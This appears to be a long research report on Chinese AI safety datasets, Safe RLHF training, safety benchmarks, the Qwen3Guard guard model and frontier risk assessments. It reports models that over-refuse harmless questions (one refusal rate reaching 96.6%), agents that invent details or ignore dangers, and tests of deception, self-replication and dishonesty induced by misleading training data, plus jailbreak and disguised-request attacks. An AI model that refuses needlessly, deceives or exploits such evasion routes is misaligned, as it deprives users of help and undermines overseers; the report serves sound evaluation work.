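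This procedure replaced a one-step process that had failed. Annotators had disagreed with the researchers over topics such as gun control and over whether a factually wrong answer is harmful, and the researchers rejected every batch for two weeks. Over two months, the annotators' agreement with the researchers rose from 60–70% to around 90%, partly because of the new procedure.

Annotators agreed with one another 81.68% of the time on whether a pair was safe, 62.39% on which answer was more helpful and 60.91% on which was less harmful. Random guessing would produce about 51% agreement on the first question and 50% on the other two. The safe/unsafe labels are therefore fairly consistent, but the comparisons are noisy.

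BeaverTails is released under CC BY-NC 4.0, which lets people share and adapt the data with credit but forbids commercial use. Its questions came from datasets under the MIT and Apache licences, which allow commercial use, so Peking University added the restriction itself. Later users have sometimes misreported the licence. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026), for example, lists it as CC BY 4.0, which allows commercial use. A company that relied on that description could breach the actual terms.

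### How Safe RLHF works

In ordinary RLHF, people choose which of two answers is better overall, so they have to weigh helpfulness against harm. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) trained one model on judgements of helpfulness and another on judgements of harm.

The reward model gives an answer y to a question x a score for helpfulness, R(y,x). It predicts that people will prefer answer y₁ to answer y₂ with probability

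σ(R(y₁,x) − R(y₂,x)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

If the first answer scores 2 points higher, for example, the predicted probability that a person will choose it is 88%. Training adjusts the model to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

The cost model scores harmfulness, C(y,x), in much the same way. But comparisons determine only the differences between scores, and adding 10 to every score would change none of the predictions. A limit on cost needs a fixed zero point. Dai and colleagues supply one with the safe/unsafe labels. Let y₁ be the more harmful answer in a pair, and let s be +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. The cost model then learns by minimising

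−log σ(C(y₁) − C(y₂)) − log σ(s₁C(y₁)) − log σ(s₂C(y₂)).

The first term puts the answers in the right order, and the other two push unsafe answers above zero and safe ones below it.

Ideally, every answer the language model could give would have a cost of zero or less. Nobody can check them all, so Dai and colleagues limit the average instead:

maximise E[R(y,x)] subject to E[C(y,x)] ≤ −d.

The developer chooses d, and a larger d makes the limit stricter. Write J for E[C(y,x)] + d, the amount by which the average cost exceeds the limit. The standard way to handle such a constraint is to turn it into a penalty with an adjustable weight λ, the Lagrange multiplier:

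min over θ, max over λ ≥ 0, of −E[R(y,x)] + λJ.

Here θ stands for the language model's weights. Training alternates between changing θ to make the expression smaller, which means more helpful and less harmful answers, and changing λ to make it larger. When the answers are too harmful, J is positive and λ goes up, so the next update to the model puts more weight on harm. When the average cost is under the limit, J is negative and λ goes down, which shifts weight back toward helpfulness.

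The rule for updating λ is

ln λ′ = ln λ + αλJ,

where α sets the size of the step. Working with the logarithm keeps λ positive, and the extra factor of λ appears because the derivative of λJ with respect to ln λ is λJ.

In the third round of training, λ started at 1, α was 0.04 and the limit was −3, so d was 3. Suppose the average cost is −1. Most answers may be safe, but the average still exceeds the limit, and J = −1 + 3 = 2. Then

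ln λ′ = 0 + 0.04 × 1 × 2 = 0.08, so λ′ ≈ 1.083.

Now suppose that the model improves and the average cost falls to −5. J is −2, and

ln λ″ = 0.08 − 0.04 × 1.083 × 2 ≈ −0.007, so λ″ ≈ 0.993.

The algorithm weights helpfulness by 1/(1 + λ) in each update to the model. This weight falls from 50% to 48% after the first step and returns to just over 50% after the second. Each step changes the weight only slightly, but as long as the answers remain too harmful, λ keeps growing and the weight keeps falling.

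### Three rounds of training on Alpaca

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B. In each of three rounds, they generated answers, had people label them, trained new reward and cost models, and fine-tuned the language model. From the second round on, they also attacked the current model to find questions it handled badly, and added these to the training set.

Annotators judged 53.08% of Alpaca's answers to the team's test questions harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. The final model was also more helpful, so it hadn't simply learned to refuse. Dai and colleagues compared the models using Elo ratings, which convert wins and losses into points, as in chess. Based on human judgements, the final model gained 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness, equivalent to winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons with Alpaca. Based on GPT-4's judgements, the gains were 245 and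 268.

Safe RLHF compared a multiplier on harm that changes during training with seven fixed weights, from 0.01 to 100. None of the fixed weights did as well, according to GPT-4. Annotators also agreed more often when they labeled helpfulness and safety separately. They agreed on 69.00% of helpfulness comparisons and 66.53% of safety comparisons, but on only 61.65% when they had to give one overall preference.

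These were strong results for 2023, though the conditions were favourable. The same team wrote or selected the test questions, used the same harm categories for training and testing, and held back some of its own attack questions for the test. Alpaca also had a lot of room to improve. In a test for the BeaverTails paper, Vicuna-7B, a chatbot of similar age and size, was already about as safe as OpenAI's GPT-3.5. In the same paper, Ji and colleagues show that an early Safe RLHF model could still give dangerous answers, including about self-harm, when set to vary its wording more. Setting the variation close to zero made it much safer, but developers often want some variation in a chatbot's answers.

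### Newer models and other media

The Safe RLHF paper appeared after Meta had released Llama 2, and Dai and colleagues listed their older base model as a limitation. The group's next dataset partly addressed this by including answers from models based on the first three generations of Llama. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) describes 265,000 question-and-answer pairs, which 28 people labelled with help from AI models, using 19 harm categories and three levels of severity. The dataset also has 166,800 comparisons, under the same non-commercial licence.

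Ji and colleagues applied Safe RLHF to three generations of Alpaca, using each dataset in turn, and counted how often the trained model's answers were less harmful than the untrained model's:

| Model | Trained on BeaverTails | Trained on PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 1 (LLaMA) | 83.7% | 86.5% |
| Alpaca 2 (Llama 2) | 63.8% | 94.0% |
| Alpaca 3 (Llama 3) | 77.1% | 92.5% |

BeaverTails did almost as well as the new dataset on the model that had written BeaverTails' answers, but much worse on the two later models. This suggests that safety data loses value as models change, although the new dataset did clearly better on all three when the trained models were compared directly.

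*Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the method to images. It keeps the same rule for updating the multiplier and comes with BeaverTails-V, a dataset of image-based questions with 20 detailed harm categories and graded severity.

Align-Anything, from December 2024, covers text, images, audio and video, but it has less to do with safety. *Align Anything* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) aims to make models follow instructions better, and annotators scored answers on qualities such as accuracy and detail. Staff of Huawei, Alibaba and the start-up Baichuan co-wrote the paper. The 200,000 items in Align-Anything also carry the non-commercial licence.

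Judging other media was harder than judging text. In a check on 100 pairs for each type of task, agreement on which answer was better fell from 73.2% for text to 58.7% for audio generated from text. Adding written criticism and suggestions raised the audio figure to 64.3%. Ji and colleagues therefore trained a model to write such feedback, had other models use it to revise their answers, and used the original and revised answers as new training pairs. They report gains that were on average 5.83 times as large as those from ordinary RLHF, though some of the gains compared were tiny. On video questions, one ordinary method raised a model's score from 3.01 to 3.03, while adding feedback raised it to 3.29.

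### Noise in the labels

BeaverTails includes several labels for each pair, so users can decide how to treat disagreement between annotators. *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens* (2025) treats a pair as unsafe if any annotator did. This labels fewer harmful examples as safe, but it probably also labels some harmless ones as unsafe.

Using the comparisons without the safety labels causes a different problem, because the preferred answer is only the safer of the two and both may be harmful. For *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) needed pairs of one safe and one unsafe answer. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to judge 43,452 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, and it rated 82.2% of the preferred answers unsafe.

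This matters for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular alternative to RLHF that trains on the pairs without a reward model. DPO on such data teaches a model to favour the less harmful of two harmful answers, when it should give neither. Kumar and colleagues call the labels "effectively inverted". That seems too strong, because the two answers may well be in the right order. Safe RLHF is less exposed to the problem because its cost model learns from the safe/unsafe labels as well as the order.

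Kumar and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University released a filtered dataset that combines PKU-SafeRLHF with Anthropic's HH-RLHF. HH-RLHF had the opposite fault to PKU-SafeRLHF, with 87.2% of its rejected answers rated safe. They used the filtered dataset to train models as recent as Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, so PKU-SafeRLHF remains useful for newer models once cleaned.

### Whose idea of harm

The BeaverTails paper acknowledges that its annotators had similar cultural backgrounds and may represent a narrow range of preferences. The instructions to annotators also contain political judgements, such as including encouragement to join demonstrations in the category for violence and incitement. Much of the rest would be uncontroversial in most countries, and many of the examples are American, such as an insult to Trump supporters that the guide marks as unsafe.

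PKU-SafeRLHF goes further, with a first category of endangering national security whose examples include "undermining government credibility" and discussing "private reactionary topics". It counts an unauthorised, medium-sized protest as moderate harm. Its severity definitions also draw on foreign sources, including American film ratings and Anthropic's safety policy. Even so, a model trained on all these labels might refuse to help someone organise a peaceful march.

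Because the datasets record the category of each harm, a user can leave out pairs in unwanted categories. A user can also relabel the data, as *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMS* (2026) did for BeaverTails and the Safe RLHF data because its criteria differed from theirs. The *Configurable Reward Model* paper instead uses a scoring model that adapts to whichever safety policy the user gives it.

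*CourtGuard* (2026) points out that BeaverTails can label a question-and-answer pair as safe if the question is harmful but the answer is a refusal, whereas many moderation datasets treat the harmful question itself as a violation. Anyone who merges the two kinds of data without accounting for this difference will train a model on contradictory labels.

### One score for many harms

Safe RLHF measures insults, fraud and terrorism with a single harm score, called the cost, and limits its average, so a model can meet the limit even if one answer in ten is very harmful. For example, if nine answers have a cost of −5 and a tenth has a cost of +12, the average is −3.3, which satisfies the third round's limit of −3.

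BeaverTails also tested replacing the single score with 14 classifiers, one for each category. GPT-4 preferred the single-score model's answers to the original Alpaca's for harmlessness in 82.57% of cases. That fell to 64.50% when training used the highest of the 14 probabilities as the cost, and to 59.07% when it used their mean. This is good evidence that one score works better for harm in general. It doesn't show that the score gives enough weight to rare, severe harms, because these hardly affect an overall win rate.

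Safe reinforcement learning allows any number of constraints, each with its own limit and multiplier. Instead of using a single score for all harms, a developer could set a much stricter limit for weapons than for rudeness. That would require reliable labels for every category, and BeaverTails has few examples of some, such as child abuse.

Most of the newer methods change how training enforces the limit. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes several. HC-RLHF replaces the limit on average cost with a high-confidence statistical guarantee, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs, which should make rare bad answers harder to hide. SafeDPO uses simpler supervised training instead of reinforcement learning. The paper's own method balances reward against cost while the model is writing, without changing its weights. *Certifiable Safe RLHF*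 (2025) uses a fixed penalty in place of the moving multiplier. These changes don't by themselves distinguish between kinds of harm.

### Whether the training lasts

Safety training on an open-weight model also has to survive fine-tuning by later users, and the Peking group's own research gives reason to doubt that it will. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that models are "elastic", meaning that they tend to return to the behaviour they learned in their first round of training.

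Their explanation is based on the sizes of the datasets. When further fine-tuning disturbs a model, the theory predicts that the shift away from what it learned from each earlier dataset is inversely proportional to that dataset's size. If the original training data was 1,000 times larger than the safety data, the model moves 1,000 times further from what it learned from the safety data than from what it learned originally. The proof relies on strong simplifications, including treating the model as a program that compresses all the datasets together. But Ji and colleagues also saw models revert in experiments, and the effect was stronger in larger models and in those whose original training used more data.

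*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) cites earlier work reporting that as few as ten examples can compromise a model's safety and that even harmless data can weaken it.

Fine-tuning on harmless data weakens some models' safety training much more than others'. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes a new training method that made a model safe again after its refusals had been removed. When the researchers then fine-tuned the model on 400 harmless conversations, one version's score for helping with harmful requests, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.09 to 0.83, and another's rose from 0.08 to 0.91. Meta's safety-trained Llama 3 8B Instruct stayed at 0.12 after the same fine-tuning. A possible reason, which the researchers didn't test, is that the new method had made only a small change to the weights, which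 the later fine-tuning overrode.

Their method wasn't Safe RLHF, so a model trained with Safe RLHF might stay safer after further fine-tuning. But Kumar and colleagues used a similar set-up with the Peking data, making small weight changes to models without built-in refusals. Anyone who adds safety this way should test the model again after fine-tuning it further, even if the new data is harmless.

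## Safety benchmarks and guard models

Safety training can fail, wear off or teach a model to refuse too much, so developers need to test the result. Chinese groups publish well-known benchmarks for this, as well as guard models that can grade a model's answers.

### How a benchmark works

Benchmark developers first list the harms they want to test for, such as fraud, self-harm and leaks of private data. They then collect items for each harm from older datasets or exams, or write new ones, often with a language model's help. After removing duplicates and mistakes, they choose a scoring rule. For multiple-choice questions, a program can check whether the model chose the correct option. For written answers, a person or another model labels each one safe or unsafe. The safety rate is the share of answers labeled safe. Researchers who try to trick the model often report the attack success rate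 instead, which is the share labeled unsafe.

A judge's mistakes matter most when unsafe answers are rare. Suppose 2% of a model's answers are unsafe, and the judge catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. The measured rate is 0.90 × 2% + 0.05 × 98% = 6.7%, more than three times the true rate. A model with no unsafe answers would score 5%. Small differences in score between two fairly safe models may therefore not reflect a real difference in safety.

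The main Chinese safety benchmarks test models in different ways. *SafetyBench* (Zhang, Lei et al., 2023) gives models a multiple-choice exam. *SALAD-Bench* (Li, Dong et al., 2024) sends them harmful requests. *Agent-SafetyBench* (Zhang, Cui et al., 2024) gives them software tools and records how the models use them.

| | SafetyBench | SALAD-Bench | Agent-SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead institution | Tsinghua University | Shanghai AI Laboratory | Tsinghua University |
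| Size | 11,435 questions | About 30,000 items, of which 21,000 are plain requests | 2,000 cases in 349 simulated environments |
| Language | Chinese and English | English | English |
| Harm categories | 7 | 66, grouped into 16 tasks and 6 domains | 8 |
| Scoring | Matching the correct option | Judge model | Judge model |
| Best result at launch | GPT-4: 89.2% correct in Chinese, 88.9% in English | Claude 2: 99.77% safe on plain requests, 88.02% under attack | Claude 3 Opus: 59.8% safe |

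These results are now history, because OpenAI and Anthropic have replaced all these models several times.

### SafetyBench

SafetyBench's categories are offensiveness, bias, physical health, mental health, illegal activities, ethics, and privacy and property. About 2,000 questions came from exams, many of them from Chinese middle schools, and ChatGPT drafted about 3,500 more. Most of the rest came from existing datasets. A commercial service translated each question so the whole test exists in both Chinese and English. Random guessing would score 36.7%.

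GPT-4 led the next-best model by almost nine points in Chinese, but part of that lead may come from how Zhang and colleagues checked the questions. They rechecked only those on which GPT-4 disagreed with the official answer, then removed bad questions and corrected wrong answers. To justify this, they sampled 100 questions on which GPT-4 had agreed with the official answer and found 97 of them sound. But when GPT-4 agreed with a wrong official answer, it was still marked correct, and models that gave the right answer were marked wrong.

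Several Chinese companies' online models refused to answer any question containing a sensitive keyword. To include them, the team made a filtered Chinese test of 2,100 questions. On this test, the Chinese model ChatGLM2 scored 86.8%, close to GPT-4's 89.7%.

### SALAD-Bench

SALAD-Bench has three layers of categories, so a user can check for a weakness in one area even when the overall score is good. Its makers took harmful requests from public datasets and generated more with a version of GPT-3.5 fine-tuned on about 500 harmful examples. They removed harmless requests using a scoring model from Peking University's Safe RLHF project. Three language models then sorted the requests into categories, and the team kept only those on which all three agreed.

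The benchmark also has 5,000 requests strengthened by jailbreak methods, and these changed the ranking completely. Alibaba's Qwen-72B fell from 94.40% safe answers to 6.94%, and Google's Gemini Pro from 88.32% to 19.98%. But Li and colleagues had generated about 240,000 such requests, tried them on a set of models and kept those that drew the most unsafe answers. Many of the low scores therefore reflect attacks that had already worked on those models. A newer model might do better partly because it wasn't used to select the requests.

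To grade written answers, the team trained its own judge, MD-Judge, from a small French model, Mistral-7B. They measured its accuracy with the F1 score, which combines precision (P), the share of flagged answers that are really harmful, with recall (R), the share of harmful answers that the judge flags:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

A judge with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6, for example, has an F1 of 0.72. On SALAD-Bench's attack requests, MD-Judge scored 0.873, GPT-4 0.827 and Meta's Llama Guard 0.085. MD-Judge and GPT-4 were about equally accurate on two outside benchmarks, which suggests that MD-Judge hadn't just learned patterns specific to SALAD-Bench.

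### Agent-SafetyBench

An agent is a model that can act through software, for example by sending email or changing a file. In Agent-SafetyBench, the model reads an instruction and a list of tools, then either calls a tool or replies. It receives results from simulated tools until it gives its final answer, and a judge then reads the whole record. In one case, a user asks for the current infection rate. One tool returns a false figure of 50%, which the agent could detect by using another tool. The agent fails if it passes on the figure without checking it.

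On average, the 16 agents were safe in 68.4% of cases without tools but only 30.4% with them. Zhang and colleagues found that agents invented missing details, used tools marked as unreliable, and overlooked obvious dangers such as turning off every fire alarm. Adding warnings about these failures to the prompt helped the stronger models somewhat, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet still scored below 70%. Many of these failures are closer to carelessness than to helping a criminal, so the total score doesn't measure the same thing as a refusal test.

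The judge agreed with human labels on 91.5% of 200 records from Gemini 1.5 Flash, while GPT-4o agreed on 75.5%. The judge was trained on 4,000 records of two of the tested models attempting the same 2,000 cases, so every case was already in its training data. It may be less accurate on agents that behave differently from those of 2024.

In August 2026, the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) still reported as the benchmark's main finding that none of the 16 agents scored above 60%. The benchmark had more cases than any other safety benchmark in the survey. Some newer tests are smaller but more realistic. *OpenAgentSafety* (2025) tested models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 on 356 tasks with real tools inside an isolated system. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) runs 580 scenarios on software that companies use to build agents, instead of simulated Python environments.

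### OpenCompass and OpenEval

OpenCompass runs benchmarks from many groups, so it has no single size or headline score. It provides one interface for them, much as EasyEdit does for editing methods, and publishes leaderboards. Users can test capability and safety in the same session, but the safety results are only as good as the benchmarks they select.

*OpenEval* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) is a fixed collection of datasets for testing Chinese models, with 12 on capability, seven on alignment and six on safety. It uses "alignment" for bias, offensive language and illegal content, and "safety" for the anticipated risks of advanced models, such as seeking power. The first round of tests covered models with 7 billion to 72 billion parameters and found weaknesses in both alignment and safety. Most items in the other Chinese benchmarks concern everyday harms, though newer suites such as ForesightSafety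 Bench focus more on severe risks.

### How Qwen3Guard works

Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen3Guard in 2025 under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, in sizes of 0.6 billion, 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), it supports 119 languages and dialects.

Most earlier guard models label a text either safe or unsafe, but organisations differ on what counts as unsafe. Qwen3Guard adds a third label, "controversial", which users can treat as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). It also classifies the harm as violence, non-violent crime, sexual content, personal information, self-harm, unethical acts, politically sensitive topics or copyright violation. It has an extra category, for jailbreaks, that applies only to prompts.

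People seldom use the label "controversial" consistently, so the team assigned it based on disagreement between models. They split about 1.19 million training examples in half and trained a strict and a lenient classifier on each half by varying the proportions of safe and unsafe examples. Each pair then classified the half it hadn't seen, and the team labelled a text "controversial" if the two classifiers disagreed.

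Qwen3Guard has two versions. Qwen3Guard-Gen reads a complete prompt or answer and writes out its verdict. Qwen3Guard-Stream labels each token of an answer as the chatbot produces it. It flags the answer only after two suspicious tokens in a row, so that a single suspicious token doesn't stop a harmless answer.

To train the streaming version, the team had to find where each harmful answer became harmful. They cut the answer off after each token and had several models continue it many times. If at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial, they asked another model whether the text so far was already unsafe. The first token to fail both checks marked the boundary. In a test on 813 answers, the first alarm fell in the sentence that human annotators had chosen about 86% of the time. Detection was harder when the text included reasoning, in which a model works through a problem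 before answering. In those cases, the guard found unsafe content within 128 tokens 66.8% of the time. On ordinary classification, the streaming version was about two points less accurate than the non-streaming version.

### Qwen3Guard against foreign guard models

The technical report compares Qwen3Guard with models from Meta, Google, Nvidia and research groups. The table gives average F1 scores, multiplied by 100, for the largest Qwen3Guard-Gen and the best competitor:

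| Material | Qwen3Guard | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|
| English prompts | 90.0 | 87.0 (PolyGuard) |
| English answers | 83.9 | 79.9 (WildGuard) |
| Chinese prompts | 85.1 | 68.4 (PolyGuard) |
| Chinese answers | 87.1 | 63.0 (Nvidia's NemoGuard) |
| Prompts in 40 languages | 85.0 | 80.9 (PolyGuard) |
| Answers in 17 languages | 77.6 | 74.0 (PolyGuard) |

Qwen3Guard's averages use whichever mode did better on each dataset, but a user with unlabelled data can't tell which mode that is. When the same mode is used for all seven sets of English prompts, its average is about 86 in either mode, slightly below PolyGuard's. It still leads on English answers, with an average of 83.6 in strict mode.

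Qwen3Guard's large lead in Chinese depends heavily on one of Alibaba's own datasets, which covers politically sensitive topics. Without it, the lead over the best competitor shrinks from 16.7 points to 4.9 on prompts, and from 24.1 to 9.9 on answers. Much of the original gap therefore reflects a rule that the makers of the other guards hadn't tried to enforce.

Qwen3Guard's 119 languages are unevenly represented in its training data. Nearly half the examples were in Chinese or English, and the team translated material into 15 other languages. For most of the rest, Qwen3Guard relies on what the underlying Qwen3 model learned about them.

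### What Chinese-language tests add

Safety training uses more English than Chinese material, so it may work less well in Chinese. GPT-4 scored almost the same in both languages on SafetyBench, but that benchmark tests knowledge in plain wording. Guard models provide clearer evidence of a gap. When Alibaba translated a set of English prompts into Chinese, WildGuard's F1 score fell from 88.9 to 82.0 and NemoGuard's from 81.6 to 60.7. PolyGuard, which was built for many languages, lost less than a point. Translation errors may explain some of the decline, but PolyGuard's result suggests that they don't explain most of it.

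Translated questions also miss the ways Chinese speakers disguise forbidden requests. *CSSBench* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten small Chinese models on about 900 disguised requests in six areas, using Qwen3Guard to judge the answers. Each model gave unsafe answers to between 31% and 39% of the requests.

For comparison, the researchers asked for the same things in plain Chinese. Disguising the requests raised Qwen3-8B's rate of unsafe answers by an average of 48% across the six areas. For sexual content, the rate doubled to 76%. Tencent's three Hunyuan models did slightly better with disguised wording, mainly because they already gave many unsafe answers to plain requests. CSSBench shows that safety training can fail when a Chinese request is reworded. It doesn't show whether safety training in English carries over to Chinese, because it has no English version and tests no foreign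 models. The models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may recognise more disguises.

Zaghouani, Aldous and Gao (2026), in *Beyond English and Evasion*, introduced ChiSafe-PAS, a set of 1,897 prompts about self-harm and violence, drugs, fraud, and satire. The prompts are in Chinese, but the team that made the benchmark works at Northwestern University in Qatar. Annotators labelled each prompt with the correct type of response: refuse, answer helpfully, or redirect the user, for instance towards professional help. These labels are more informative than safe/unsafe ones for prompts from people in distress, whom a flat refusal might harm.

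Zaghouani and colleagues left testing models on ChiSafe-PAS to later work, so it has produced no evidence about models so far. The prompt set is also unfinished, with full labels for 1,544 prompts but for only 147 of the 500 on self-harm and violence. One undergraduate, a native speaker, wrote all the prompts, and a second person reviewed the labels but did not label the prompts independently.

### Knowing the answer and acting on it

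A model that picks the safe option on a multiple-choice test may still give dangerous help when asked. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) therefore treats SafetyBench as a complement to jailbreak tests. The multiple-choice format can also affect the score. *When Choices Become Risks* (2026) cites earlier findings that reordering the options can change a model's choice.

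To check whether SafetyBench scores predict behaviour, Zhang and colleagues turned 70 difficult questions into ordinary requests and had people grade six models' written answers. Models that scored higher on SafetyBench also wrote safer answers, with a correlation of 0.91 for open-ended requests, but the estimate is imprecise with only six models. The requests were also innocent, such as how to stop food drying out in a microwave, so they tested whether a model gives dangerous advice by mistake, not whether it would help someone who wants to do harm.

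In Zhang and colleagues' check, all six models did better on open-ended requests than on the exam, because they rarely brought up the bad options unprompted. In CSSBench, where the user wants something harmful, models did worse on open-ended requests, giving unsafe responses to roughly 45–65% of them, compared with about 30% of multiple-choice questions.

InternLM-20B's low score on SALAD-Bench's multiple-choice questions is weak evidence of how safe the model is. The model, from Shanghai AI Laboratory, got only 3.85% of these questions right but answered 96.81% of plain harmful requests safely. Li and colleagues attribute the low score to the model's weakness at following instructions.

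### Contamination and saturation

If a model has seen the test questions in training, it may remember the answers, which researchers call contamination. SafetyBench is at risk because it draws on exam papers from a public website. SALAD-Bench and Agent-SafetyBench reuse older public datasets, and CSSBench adapts items from earlier Chinese benchmarks. One dataset that ends up in training data can therefore affect several tests that look independent.

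Zaghouani and colleagues tried to avoid contamination by writing new prompts and sharing them only on request. This probably helps for a while, though anyone who tests a commercial model over the internet sends the prompts to its developer. A tester can look for contamination by rewording the questions and seeing whether the score drops.

Benchmarks also become saturated when the best models score so highly that the test can't tell them apart. SALAD-Bench's plain requests were saturated at launch, because Claude 2 scored within 0.23 points of the maximum. GPT-4 scored 89% on SafetyBench, which left more room for improvement, but some of the questions it missed may have been ambiguous or wrong. Researchers can still use a saturated test to check whether fine-tuning has damaged a model's safety training.

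### Over-refusal

A model can get an excellent safety score by refusing everything. The Qwen team showed this when it used Qwen3Guard to train Qwen3-4B, a small chatbot. When the team rewarded only safety, the chatbot's safety rate rose from 47.5% to 99.7%, but its refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. With an added reward for helpfulness and a penalty for refusing, the chatbot was safe 86.5% of the time and had a refusal rate of 5.3%. A large Qwen model judged safety in all these cases. WildGuard rated the final version 98.1% safe, almost 12 points higher than the Qwen judge did.

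CSSBench includes 250 harmless questions on sensitive subjects, such as one about the literary value of sex scenes in a classic Ming novel. Its main score combines unsafe answers to harmful requests with refusals of these harmless questions. Hunyuan-1.8B gave the fewest unsafe answers, at about 31%, but ranked fifth overall. Its combined error of 41.11% implies that it refused more than three-quarters of the harmless questions, compared with about 16% for Qwen3-8B, which ranked first.

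Some of these failures may not have been refusals. Zhou and colleagues define over-refusal as the share of harmless questions a model refuses, but they report using Qwen3Guard's verdict on whether the answer was safe. Qwen3Guard's separate label for refusals would have suited the purpose better. The judge and the winning model also come from the same company. The researchers spot-checked the judge's labels by hand, but a second judge from another developer would make the ranking more convincing.

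### Political content

Almost every country considers fraud, stolen personal data and instructions for making explosives harmful. Countries agree less about sexual content, since much of what Chinese rules forbid is legal elsewhere. They differ most on political content, which Chinese benchmark makers have handled in different ways.

SafetyBench has no category for politically sensitive topics. An earlier list of harms from the same Tsinghua group had a sensitive-topics category, but Zhang and colleagues dropped it because the right answers might differ between Chinese and English contexts. None of Agent-SafetyBench's eight categories is political either, though one covers breaking the law without specifying which country's law applies.

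CSSBench has a category called "public and political safety". The name could cover both false rumours that cause a panic, which many governments worry about, and criticism of officials, which democracies protect. A foreign user has to read the items to see which of these they test. In the published results, however, leaving this category out and averaging the other five changes every model's rate of unsafe answers by less than one percentage point. Leaving out sexual content instead lowers Qwen3-8B's rate from about 35% to 26%.

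Qwen3Guard defines politically sensitive content fairly narrowly, as deliberate falsehoods about government actions, historical events or public figures that are "demonstrably untrue". Outsiders can't easily check whether it follows this definition, because the political test set is internal to Alibaba. The foreign guard models tested scored between 5.7 and 48.3 F1 on the set's prompts, compared with 88.6 for Qwen3Guard. If the labels follow Chinese content rules, a low score may just mean that a guard allows speech that is legal where it was developed.

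ChiSafe-PAS treats political satire as harmless but calls for the model to redirect the user instead of refusing or joining in. One prompt asks for a fable about recent events among people at the top, without real names. Many users outside China would expect a chatbot to write the fable and would consider redirection a form of over-refusal.

Foreign users can usually remove political items. The *CSSBench* dataset card lists a domain field for every item, so a short filter can drop the political ones. ChiSafe-PAS also labels its satire. Users must then recalculate the total, since the published scores include every item. With Qwen3Guard, users can ignore alarms in the category "politically sensitive topics", after reading a sample to check that they don't include other harms. Someone launching a product in China would keep all these items.

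Using Qwen3Guard to supply the reward for training requires more care. The Qwen team's method penalises unsafe answers in every category. A developer who copies it with political prompts in the training set could teach a model to avoid political subjects, and removing political questions from the final test would only hide the change.

### Whether anyone maintains the benchmarks

A benchmark needs new questions as old ones leak or become too easy, and a leaderboard needs results for new models. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, checked on three Chinese safety benchmarks in 2025 for his newsletter, ChinAI, and found a lack of follow-through.

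SuperCLUE, a Chinese benchmarking group, launched a safety test in September 2023. It posted weekly about its other benchmarks but never again about this one, and the test's code page showed no updates after January 2024. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Fudan University released Flames, a benchmark of Chinese values, in November 2023. Its code page showed no updates after that December, and OpenCompass still showed the original results.

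CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, did much better and published new results every quarter. But its tests had become narrower. The first round, in April 2024, covered whether models showed a desire for power or hostility to humanity, while the round for early 2025 covered only hallucination (made-up facts). CAICT also doesn't disclose which company's model got which score, so outsiders can't use the results to choose a model.

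Ding thought "abandoned" was probably too harsh. SuperCLUE had published a separate security benchmark with a police research institute in December 2024, and companies can run old tests privately. He didn't check comparable foreign benchmarks, so his findings don't show that Chinese ones are worse maintained. The newer CSSBench has had at least some attention since its launch. A copy on Hugging Face shows an update in July 2026, about six months after the paper.

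## Chinese and foreign assessments of the same models

Two testers can examine the same model and report different dangers, because the result depends on which tests they run, how hard they attack the model and how much risk they will accept. If Chinese and foreign testers usually agreed despite these differences, each side could rely on some of the other's results instead of repeating the work. Chinese institutes now assess American models, and the US government assesses Chinese ones. But they have seldom measured the same risk in the same version of a model, so most comparisons of their results are rough.

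### The Chinese programmes

Shanghai AI Laboratory published *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* in July 2025. The report follows a framework the laboratory wrote with Concordia AI. That framework considers where people deploy a model, who or what might cause harm, and which abilities would make the harm possible. It sets a yellow line as an early warning and a red line for unacceptable risk. The laboratory tested about 20 Chinese and Western models in seven areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical dangers, persuasion and manipulation, AI research outside human control, deception, self-replication, and collusion between agents.

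No model crossed a red line, or even the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Only some reasoning models crossed the yellow line for deception or self-replication. According to Import AI, a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, agents in the cyber tests attempted nine attacks based on real software flaws and two that required getting past a web firewall. They did well at simple attacks, such as inserting database commands into a web form, but were bad at scouting a target, and none completed an attack from start to finish. In biology, the best models beat human experts at spotting errors in laboratory protocols.

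Version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of eight Chinese and five American models in five of the seven areas, excluding collusion and the combined area of biology and chemistry. The cyber tests used CyBench, a set of hacking puzzles from Stanford, and the laboratory's own PACEbench, which now has 32 simulated environments. The models solved easy and moderately hard puzzles quickly but failed those that needed long planning. They usually succeeded on the first try or not at all, because they were poor at correcting their own mistakes. In the deception tests, training a model on data that was only 1–5% misleading was enough to make it dishonest on unrelated subjects.

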